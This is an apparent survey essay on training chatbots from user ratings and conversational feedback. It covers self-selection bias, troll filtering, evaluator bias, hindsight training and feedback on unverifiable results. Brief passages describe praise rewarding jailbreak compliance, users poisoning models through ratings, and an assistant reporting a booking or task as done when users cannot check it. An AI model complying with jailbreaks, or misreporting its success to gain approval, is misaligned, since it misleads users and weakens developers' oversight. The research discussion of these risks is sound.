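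People choose what to rate partly by their opinion of it. In a survey of music listeners, *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) found that 65% said their preferences affected whether they rated a song. Most rated songs they loved more often than songs they hated or felt neutral about. With chatbots, silence is harder to interpret because both satisfied and unhappy users may stop giving feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages and notes that satisfied users often end the conversation instead. People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) said they stopped giving feedback if the AI got basic things wrong more than twice.

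Self-selection among raters can make the worse of two answers look better. Suppose answer A satisfies 80% of users and answer B satisfies 60%. Dissatisfied users rate either answer 2% of the time. Satisfied users also rate B 2% of the time, but they rate A only 0.5% of the time, perhaps because A settles the question at once while B ends with a friendly goodbye. (In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.) If 10,000 users see each answer, A gets 40 positive and 40 negative ratings, while B gets 120 positive and 80 negative. B's ratings are then 60% positive, compared with 50% for A.

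| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 40 | 120 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 40 | 80 |
| Approval among those who rated | 50% | 60% |

Every rating in this example is accurate, so correcting for flip rates wouldn't help. More data wouldn't help either. With a million users per answer, A would still get 50% approval and B 60%, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong choice.

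The distortion is easiest to see in odds, the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one:

odds of approval = odds of satisfaction × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users).

For A this is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and for B it is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the ratio of the two rating rates were 0.25 for both answers, approval would be 50% for A and 27% for B. Both figures would be too low, but A would correctly rank above B. Self-selection can therefore reverse a ranking only when it affects the two answers differently.

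BlenderBot 3 is one of the few real deployments where self-selection can be measured, because crowdworkers judged samples of the replies that users had liked, disliked or left unrated. Based on those judgments, an estimated 82% of all 2.7 million replies were good. Users rated about 6.8% of the bad replies but only 3.3% of the good ones, so only 68% of the rated replies were good by the crowdworkers' judgment, and users gave a thumbs-up to only 48%. Self-selection explains about 14 points of the gap between 82% and 48%, and disagreement between users and crowdworkers explains the other 20. Where they disagreed, the crowdworkers may have been wrong, since they were judging other people's conversations.

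### Why reweighting is hard

The standard correction is to divide each rating by the probability that a user in that position would leave one. In the example, each thumbs-up for A represents 1/0.005 = 200 satisfied users, and each thumbs-down represents 1/0.02 = 50 dissatisfied users. The 40 thumbs-up then represent 8,000 users and the 40 thumbs-down represent 2,000, which gives the true satisfaction rate of 80%.

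But the developer sees only that 80 of the 10,000 people who saw A rated it, half of them favourably. This would happen if 80% were satisfied and rated 0.5% of the time while the rest rated 2% of the time. It would also happen if half were satisfied and everyone rated 0.8% of the time, or if only 20% were satisfied and rated four times as often as the others. No amount of feedback can distinguish these cases, because each answer has three unknowns (the share of people satisfied and the rating rates of the satisfied and the dissatisfied) and the developer observes only two numbers (how many people rated it and how many of those ratings were favourable).

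In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) show that the usual corrections can leave estimates far off. They took about 10,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had scored and counted 62.5% of them as good. They then simulated users whose response rates varied by topic and who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when the answer was bad. Only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Reweighting each topic by its overall response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because it couldn't correct for differences in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users responded within a topic.

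A statistical model with extra assumptions did better. It assumed that satisfied users rate roughly 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. The estimate rose to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, and the interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions. However, 7% was also the average rate built into the simulation. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can get such figures from any feedback channel, but a dashboard counts thumbs-up per reply, not per satisfied user. When the simulated users were no more likely to rate bad answers than good ones, the same assumptions produced an error of 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the uncorrected average.

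Signals such as copying an answer pose the same problem in a more extreme form, because there is no thumbs-down at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. Their method estimates both the probability s that the user was satisfied and the probability t that a satisfied user would copy such an answer. After the user has not copied it,

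P(satisfied) = s(1 − t)/(1 − st).

Suppose a user is satisfied with an answer with probability s, and only satisfied users copy it, each with probability t. If s is 0.8 and t is 0.9, learning that a user didn't copy the answer lowers the probability that they were satisfied from 80% to 29%. If t is 0.1, it falls only to 78%. Wang and colleagues proved that their training objective is unbiased if the method estimates s and t correctly, and the method worked well on three research datasets with simulated copying. But the copying rate equals s × t, so it isn't enough to determine either probability. If 8% of users copy an answer, it might have satisfied 80% of users, a tenth of whom copied it, or 10% of users, 80% of whom copied it. The method has to use patterns across different answers to distinguish these cases.

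A more reliable solution is to find out what the silent users thought. By checking 400 randomly chosen conversations, a developer can estimate the share of satisfied users to within about 5 percentage points. In the example above, that would be enough to show that A is better than B, which no number of volunteered ratings could do. But checking is expensive, and annotators have to guess what the user wanted. Asking users directly avoids the guessing, but the results are reliable only if most of them reply.

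### Ratings that measured something else

Some users rate in good faith but carelessly, or rate something other than what the developer intended. On eBay's Spanish site, shoppers who moved the mouse over a translated product title saw the English original and were invited to rate the translation from one to five stars. eBay collected 148,000 ratings of about 69,000 titles, and more than half of the titles averaged five stars.

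In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) asked three bilingual annotators to rate 1,000 translated product titles that shoppers had already rated. The correlation between the annotators' average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05, or effectively zero. The annotators barely agreed with each other either, so the task was hard even for people who took it seriously. Three other annotators had the easier task of accepting or rejecting a shopper's rating, and they accepted only 42% of a balanced sample of 2,000. They mostly accepted the high ratings and rejected the low ones. One listing for bean seeds had one star from shoppers and an average of 4.66 from annotators. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that some shoppers were rating the picture, the product or the purchase itself.

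The researchers also used shoppers' clicks as feedback. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the search into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on one, the researchers recorded the search and the title, which gave them 164,000 examples after filtering. They could then reward a translation for containing the shopper's own words. For instance, someone who searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) got a title that used "cerradura", a word more often used for the lock on a door, and the reward favoured "candado" instead.

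The starting model's training data was general text with no product titles. The table shows the model's BLEU score after different kinds of training. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning from star ratings | 28.2 |
| The same method with randomised ratings | 28.2 |
| Imitating translations with five stars | 34.4 |
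| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all rated translations | 34.5 |
| Imitating all clicked translations | 34.4 |
| Imitating clicked translations and rewarding search words | 34.5 |

Users' star ratings added almost nothing to what a model learned from the product-title translations of eBay's existing system. Imitating five-star translations helped a great deal, but imitating randomly chosen ones helped almost as much. Without the random selection as a comparison, the ratings would have appeared to be responsible for the improvement.

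The share of search words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% for the starting model to 63% with imitation alone and 68% with the reward. This is partly because the training rewarded exactly that, and the additional gain in BLEU was only 0.1 points. Still, searches had an advantage over star ratings, because shoppers have no reason to think hard about how many stars a title deserves, but a shopper who wants a bicycle lock has a good reason to type the right word for it. That word is a small piece of a correct translation.

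### Trolls

Other users give false feedback on purpose. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the conversations with BlenderBot 3 as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers approved of 46% of what people wrote in these conversations, compared with 75% in the others. The ratings were less affected. Crowdworkers agreed with 81% of the thumbs-up in adversarial conversations and 92% in ordinary ones, and they agreed about equally often when users marked a reply as off topic. People who insult a chatbot may still rate it honestly, so throwing out all their ratings would waste useful feedback.

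*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests ways to find users who give false labels. The researchers simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and trained a classifier on 200 of these labels. Half the users were honest and half were trolls of a particular type. The researchers trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the remaining labels, and noted where its predictions differed from the users' labels. They then removed the mismatched labels, all labels from users with too many mismatches, or both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean data.

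| Type of troll | No removal | Labels removed | Users removed | Both | All false labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Gives the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Calls everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Labels at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Writes subtly unsafe messages and calls them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

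A user's record helps identify trolls because someone who disagrees with the model eight times out of ten is probably a troll, while a helper who disagrees once may be right about a difficult message. Removing all of a user's labels didn't work well by itself, since trolls also label some messages correctly. The combination was the best or joint best method against every type of troll except the last.

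None of the methods beat ordinary training against trolls who called subtly unsafe messages safe, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was because the training data had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to counter the false labels. Removing individual labels caught only 12% of the false ones, and 71% of the labels it removed were correct. A filter that learns from the same feedback it is supposed to check can end up keeping false labels and removing correct ones.

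Judging users by their record also requires several ratings from each. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, most people would take months to give the ten labels that Ju and colleagues' simulated users had.

Xu and colleagues applied the user-level filter to 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot's users. A reward model trained on the filtered ratings classified 82.0% of replies correctly, up from 80.7% without the filter. One trained on 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered ratings to those labels raised accuracy only to 89.2%. Crowdworkers had also labelled the test set, which favours the models trained on their labels. Even so, the users' ratings added little once the developer had about a quarter as many careful labels from crowdworkers.

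### How much damage false ratings can do

Hostile ratings are a form of systematic error, and simple arithmetic gives a limit on the damage. Suppose trolls supply a share c of the ratings of each of two answers, always rejecting the better one and approving the worse one. The better answer still gets the higher approval rate only if

true gap > c/(1 − c).

If trolls give 5% of ratings, the gap between the better and worse answers has to exceed 5.3 percentage points, or 11.1 points if they give 10%. Below that, the worse answer wins however many ratings come in, as long as the trolls' share stays the same. If 5% of ratings were instead wrong at random, the developer would need only 23% more ratings to compensate.

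If the number of false ratings is fixed instead, more honest feedback dilutes them. A thousand false ratings make up 9% of the total when there are 10,000 honest ones, but only 0.1% when there are a million. This protects popular topics better than obscure ones, because trolls can concentrate on a topic that few other people rate. Low response rates also help trolls. At Meta's rate, a million replies yield only about 1,000 hearts, so 50 accounts that each add one false heart would supply nearly 5% of the total. Researchers have shown that users can poison a language model through ratings alone. Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute makes this harder for someone with one account, but it doesn't stop someone who controls many.

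## Whether ordinary conversation carries a usable training signal

Most users never press a rating button, but many tell the model in words when an answer falls short, to get a better one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user made the same request again and gave some feedback. After the fifth turn, the share rose to 83%. By comparison, only 0.1% of replies from Meta's assistant get a heart. Feedback is no longer scarce if developers can train on these messages, but researchers disagree about whether doing so makes a model better.

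### Five types of conversational feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), divides conversational feedback into five types. The researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS), a collection from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. After removing offensive and non-English conversations, they found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. The examples in the table come from an imaginary shopper who has asked for a waterproof red jacket under $80.

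| Type | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Show me red rain jackets, $80 maximum" | 37 |
| Request for clarification | "Is that one waterproof?" | 24 |
| Correction with the fix | "No, I said under $80" | 18 |
| Correction without the fix | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

Most feedback in ordinary conversation is implicit. Each feedback message expresses approval or disapproval, and may also indicate what the user wants changed. KTO and similar methods use only the approval or disapproval. In principle, the requested change is more useful, because "That's wrong" rules out only one of many possible answers, while "I said under $80" helps the model choose among the rest.

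But some of what users say applies only to them. When a shopper asks for a jacket under $80, a model can learn to respect stated price limits, which is useful with every shopper. If the same shopper adds "I'd prefer one with a hood" and the model learns to recommend hoods to everybody, its recommendations will get worse for shoppers who don't want one.

### Finding the feedback

To train on these messages, a developer needs a program that can recognise them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, search the conversations they had already labelled by hand. It flagged 134 passages, which included 58 of the 101 pieces of feedback identified by hand. In the full collection it found about 174,000 examples of feedback, with roughly 15 negative ones for every positive one. The researchers don't find this imbalance surprising, since users benefit from correcting a model but not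 from thanking it.

They then trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. An annotator preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had only been pretrained on text, not taught to hold a conversation, so almost any sample of chatbot answers might have improved them. Similarly, eBay's model learned nearly as much from randomly chosen translations as from five-star ones.

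In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. The second user message contained feedback in 58% of the LMSYS conversations and 88% of the WildChat ones. Of the 111 user messages from the fifth onwards, all but two contained feedback.

When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback in users' follow-up messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Flagging every follow-up message would have been more accurate, since about 83% of them contained feedback. The model recognised 69% of the feedback when given three-message excerpts that always ended in feedback.

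Newer models should be better at this, but they still miss subtle cases. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested models on messages that implicitly conflict with an earlier requirement. The models usually followed the latest message without noticing the conflict. When asked to classify the messages, they often chose "normal dialogue".

### Praise for harmful answers

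Praise can be a poor training signal even when a program detects it correctly. Some people say thank you after a failure, and some also praise the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found examples of such compliance when they compared 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to negative feedback, and 1,000 random requests from each collection. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic.

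In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were the worst written, according to a scoring rubric. Many were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and the praise encouraged the model to continue. In WildChat, praised requests were the best written, perhaps because users were pleased to get good answers to demanding questions. Many LMSYS users were testing chatbots, while WildChat users more often had a task to do. The same training method could therefore reward jailbreaks in one product and good work in another.

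Refusals don't explain the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of the replies that received praise, of those that received negative feedback, and of those picked at random.

### Training on the content of complaints

Since praise was unreliable, Liu and colleagues focused on negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the chatbots in the logs, write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. It wrote some after seeing only the request, and others after also reading the failed answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of these answers.

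GPT-4 graded the results on two benchmarks, where higher scores are better. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions. WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users, and the team used 500 of them.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| **LMSYS** | | | | |
| KTO, polarity only | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
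| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| Requests with complaints, answered from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| Requests with complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| **WildChat** | | | | |
| KTO, polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
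| Requests with complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The last two rows for each collection differ only in whether GPT-4o-mini received the complaint. Including the complaint improved three of the four MT-Bench scores, by up to 0.55 points, and left the fourth almost unchanged, but it lowered all four WildBench scores by between 4 and 20 points. Complaints didn't help identify useful requests. On WildBench, random requests did at least as well as requests with complaints, and on MT-Bench the results were split evenly.

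Most of the improvement came from the stronger teacher model. Training Mistral to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests, without any user feedback, nearly doubled its MT-Bench score. Compared with that training, using the content of users' complaints produced a modest gain on short questions and a loss on difficult ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at what the user hasn't said. In the jacket example, the training data would pair a request that doesn't mention hoods with an answer that treats a hood as required. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to add requirements the user never stated, which does more harm when the request is already detailed.

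### The bias of LLM evaluators

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), whose group had collected the praised answers, dispute this result. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they argue that the feedback is useful but that LLM evaluators do not detect the improvement.

The researchers had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revise flawed answers with and without feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each revision had fixed the flaw. In one set of 2,000 answers, the researchers had planted the flaws. For example, they removed a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Another set contained 1,000 answers that had drawn negative feedback in real conversations.

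| Answers and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted flaws, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

A smaller test separated the effect of feedback's polarity from the effect of its content. Telling Qwen3-8B how to fix a planted flaw raised its success rate by about 32 percentage points. Describing the problem without the solution raised it by 17 points, and saying only that something was wrong raised it by 10, so polarity alone provided about a third of the full benefit.

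Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions side by side, without seeing the feedback, it often preferred the one made without it. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because both revisions may have fixed the flaw. The researchers therefore looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed it. For planted flaws, the evaluator chose the corrected answer 55% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and 81% when Qwen3-8B had. In real conversations, the figures were only 34% and 54%. (Ties count as failures.)

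Don-Yehiya and colleagues think models have trouble recognising flaws they couldn't have fixed themselves. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash evaluate Qwen3-8B's revisions. It picked the corrected answer 88% of the time on questions where it could fix the flaw unaided, and 72% on questions where it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback included more changes of style, which may have led the evaluator to prefer them when it missed the error. If this explanation is right, LLM evaluators are least reliable at judging corrections that models can't make without user feedback.

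### How well the reply holds up

The results for planted flaws are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong and the feedback described it correctly. In real conversations, they had no record of the actual flaws. The evaluator read the user's feedback and judged whether the revision had addressed it, which gave an advantage to a model that had read the same feedback. A revision could also count as a success when the user was mistaken and the model simply complied. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe the measure as only an approximation on real data.

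People often disagreed with it too. The researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The evaluator and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on planted flaws but only 0.24 on 63 real cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If each had called 70% of revisions successful, they would have agreed 58% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed 68% of the time.

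Random mistakes by the evaluator would make the benefit of feedback look smaller than it is, so the true gap would be wider than 70% versus 89%. But a systematic preference for any revision that visibly responds to the user would make the benefit look larger. The low agreement also makes the 34% figure less reliable, because the same measure determined which revisions were correct. The evidence that evaluators are biased is therefore much stronger for planted flaws than for real conversations.

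The two studies also used different feedback. Before their experiment on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash discard feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone making the same request, such as a follow-up request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter. Both studies could be right if training on feedback that applies to everyone helps while training on the full mixture does harm.

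Finally, the reply tested revisions rather than training. The revising model could see the feedback, but a trained model has to give a better answer before the user complains. The researchers expect their findings to carry over to training. Evaluator bias could explain one of the earlier results, in which a reward model that saw only the original LMSYS request scored the answer written using the complaint higher in 19% of comparisons, compared with 48% when it also saw the complaint. Bias is a less obvious explanation for the losses on WildBench, since the same evaluator scored the same training as an improvement on MT-Bench. The bias would have to be stronger on harder tasks, which is plausible if models overlook flaws they can't fix.

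### Separating general corrections from personal wishes

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on the difference between general and personal feedback. The method splits each message into parts. It labels a part as a fix if an answer must follow it to fully satisfy the original request, and as an optional refinement if an answer could satisfy the request without following it. It labels parts as unusable if they are ambiguous, unrelated to the request or in conflict with it.

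Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real conversations this way and classed 19.4% of the parts as fixes, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as unusable. The method trains one adapter on the fixes, which change the model's default behaviour, and another to recognise when a refinement would suit the request and the draft answer.

Keeping fixes and refinements apart improved results on MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback. The full method raised the score of Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 49.8 to 53.2. When both fixes and refinements went into the model's default behaviour, the score reached only 51.1, so mixing them lost almost two thirds of the gain. This supports the explanation that personal wishes do harm when a model treats them as general rules.

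The benefits were smaller with real users. After training on real feedback, Ministral 3's win rate on new requests from the same source rose by only about 1 point. According to an LLM annotator, 97% of MemoryBench tasks came with relevant, specific and actionable feedback, compared with 50% of real tasks. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overestimate what a model can learn from real conversations.

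### Rereading an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip both the sorting of feedback and the writing of new answers. Their method needs only a request x, the answer y that the user received, and the user's next message o. The model first calculates how probable each token of the answer was, given the request. It then reads the request again, this time with the user's next message attached as guidance, and recalculates the probability of the same tokens. The advantage of token number i is

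A_i = log [P(y_i given x, o and the earlier tokens) / P(y_i given x and the earlier tokens)].

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user complains. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% before reading the complaint and 6% after. The comma's advantage is log(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 80% to 90%, its advantage is about +0.12. The model learns to stop after the first word, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part.

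The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected because it contains feedback. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo 3 7B (SFT) | Olmo 3 7B (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
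| Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Only Qwen3-4B's maths and coding score fell by more than 0.1 points, from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at working out what a user's message implies about the answer. When they trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat instead, its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4, although it still improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval. Fixed rules decide whether an answer passes IFEval, so evaluator bias can't affect the IFEval gains, but these were small, at 0.2 to 1.3 points.

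Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying ChatGPT.

Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous answer, so the researchers also tested the method on those. In one example, the model drafts a friendly email and the user then asks, "What is 27*4?" The advantages were close to zero throughout, so the exchange would hardly change the model. When the user instead asked for a more formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages. These examples were illustrative, and they don't cover mistaken feedback. If a user rejects a correct answer and the model treats the rejection as correct, the method will make the correct words less probable. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from manipulation.

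Li and colleagues tried the hindsight method on MemoryBench and got weaker results. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.2 to 49.6, while Ministral 3's fell from 49.8 to 48.7.

The method may be more useful for adapting a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. Someone who sends 30 messages a day would reach 50 exchanges in two days. But the simulated user had fixed tastes and was designed to express them, and the same model both played the user and judged the answers.

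### Learning from past conversations in a game

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest success with live users, though on a narrower task. The method assumes that a model can recognise approval and frustration even when it can't do the task itself, just as a person who hears "not again" knows that something has gone wrong without understanding what the speaker wanted.

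In their game, a human player and a model see the same ten abstract shapes. The player describes three to five of them, usually over several messages, and the model has to select exactly those. After each round of games, the original version of the model reviewed the conversations and judged from the player's later messages whether each move had been right. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the moves it had judged right.

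Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers brought back the first version in the last round, it won 33% of its games, so players' learning how to talk to the model explains very little of the improvement. The model also classified the messages reliably. Human annotators found that more than 90% of the moves it classified as positive had drawn no negative reaction.

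Versions of Chen and colleagues' model that also learned from moves that drew negative feedback did worse. By contrast, Suhr and Artzi's instruction follower did worse when they discarded negative feedback. Chen and colleagues point out that their model has a very large number of possible moves, so learning that one is wrong gives it little information about which is right. A chat assistant also has many possible answers, so a complaint with no specifics may teach it little.

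The game avoids the problems of ordinary conversation. Every player wants the model to select the right shapes, can immediately see what it selected, and has no personal preferences that would mislead the model when it plays with the next person. The players were also crowdworkers, and the experiment cost about $11,000.

### Learning from edits

An edit to a draft provides a complete alternative answer. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, treat the edited text as the preferred answer in a pair and the model's draft as the rejected one. They don't assume that the edited text is perfect, only that edits improve drafts on average. If R is the quality of a text as the user sees it, their condition is

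R(edit) − R(draft) ≥ α × [R(best possible text) − R(draft)] − ξ.

Here α is the share of the possible improvement that a useful edit achieves, and ξ allows for edits that fall short or make the text worse. If a draft is worth 5, the best possible text is worth 10 and α is 0.2, a useful edit has to produce a text worth at least 6. The researchers proved that

average shortfall from the best text ≤ (average ξ + average loss of the learner) / α.

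More edits can reduce the learner's loss, which reflects how badly it predicts which text is better, but they can't reduce the average ξ if users keep making changes that don't improve the text. With an average ξ of 0.3 and an α of 0.2, the guaranteed upper limit on the shortfall never drops below 1.5, however many edits the developer collects.

In the experiments, stronger "expert" models played the part of users. In the main test, the expert wrote several new summaries instead of editing the draft, and the weakest one that still beat the draft served as the user's improved version. After training on these, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its original version in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The result was the same when some of the new summaries were worse than the drafts they replaced, even though their share eventually exceeded 35%. Training on error-free choices between two of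 the model's own summaries gave a win rate of only 56%. When the expert instead rewrote only the last five or ten tokens of each draft, which is closer to real editing, the model's summaries still improved by the expert's measure. On a film-review task, a small model kept improving with about 40% of the pairs mislabelled.

These results show that a model can learn from imperfect improvements, but the simulated users had an advantage over real ones. The expert model both defined what counted as good and wrote the improved text, so part of the gain came from imitating a stronger model. A real user may change a draft to add a client's name or match the house style, and those changes would not improve drafts for other users.

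### An experiment to settle the dispute

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* comes closest to a decisive test of training on conversation. It had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its own unsatisfactory answers, either using the user's next message or from scratch. It then trained a separate copy of the model on each set of rewrites, using direct preference optimisation to favour the rewrite over the original. Because the model wrote both sets itself, a stronger teacher can't explain any difference between the two copies.

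| Evaluation | Rewrites from scratch | Rewrites using the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests, judged with knowledge of the user's history | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 51.2 |

User messages made a clear difference when the evaluator, OpenAI's o3, knew the user's history, but very little on general benchmarks. Both results fit the idea that much of what users write is personal. The method also depended heavily on a reward model to discard poor rewrites. With this filter, training on user messages raised the score on real requests by 23.4 points over the original model, compared with 2.5 points without it. Ten human judges preferred the trained model's answers in 72.6% of cases, but they compared them only with the original Llama's, so the result doesn't show whether the user messages were responsible.

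To settle the dispute, a developer could repeat this experiment with human judges and one more condition. Three copies of a model would each train on a different set of rewrites of the same answers. One model would write all three sets, using the user's real next message for the first, a message from a different conversation for the second, and no message for the third. The same filter would check every set. Comparing the second and third sets would show any benefit that comes merely from adding a message to the prompt. The developer would also repeat the comparison using only feedback that applies to everyone.

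The developer would then test the models on new requests without relying on LLM evaluators. Programs could check code against hidden tests, and for other tasks the people who made the requests could choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. If each answer is compared with one from a common reference model, detecting a difference as large as that between win rates of 46.3% and 52.0% would take about 1,200 judgements per model, and detecting a difference of 2 percentage points would take about 10,000. If people preferred the model trained on real messages while LLM evaluators did not, Don-Yehiya and colleagues would be right that the evaluators hide the benefit. If people also preferred the model trained without user messages, evaluator bias couldn't explain the losses that Liu and colleagues found.

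## Feedback on results the user cannot check

A shopper who complains that a jacket costs more than $80 can see the price, but people often react to results they can't see. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table and it replies, "Your table is booked for 7 pm." She sincerely thanks it, whether or not the restaurant has a record of the booking. Even a developer who interprets her message perfectly learns only that the booking appeared to succeed. Kongsilp states that a reaction can't contain information the user didn't have.

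### A ceiling on what approval can teach

Attentive, honest users can still give misleading feedback when they have no way of knowing that the model failed. In Kongsilp's simulated customer service, for example, 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. More ratings can make up for the random mistakes of careless users, and interpreting reactions better can catch some failures that users noticed but were too polite to mention. Neither helps when users can't detect the failure.

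The help users need to check a result depends on where the evidence is. If an assistant says it booked a table, a call to the restaurant can confirm it. If it writes code that runs but gives wrong answers, the evidence is on the user's screen, but finding it takes skill and time. If it advises a user on lowering their blood pressure, the advice may take months to have an effect, so even a doctor can't observe the result when the user rates the answer. Months later, the user still won't know what would have happened without the advice.

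Let v be the share of failures that users notice. If they approve of everything else, then

approval rate = 1 − v × failure rate.

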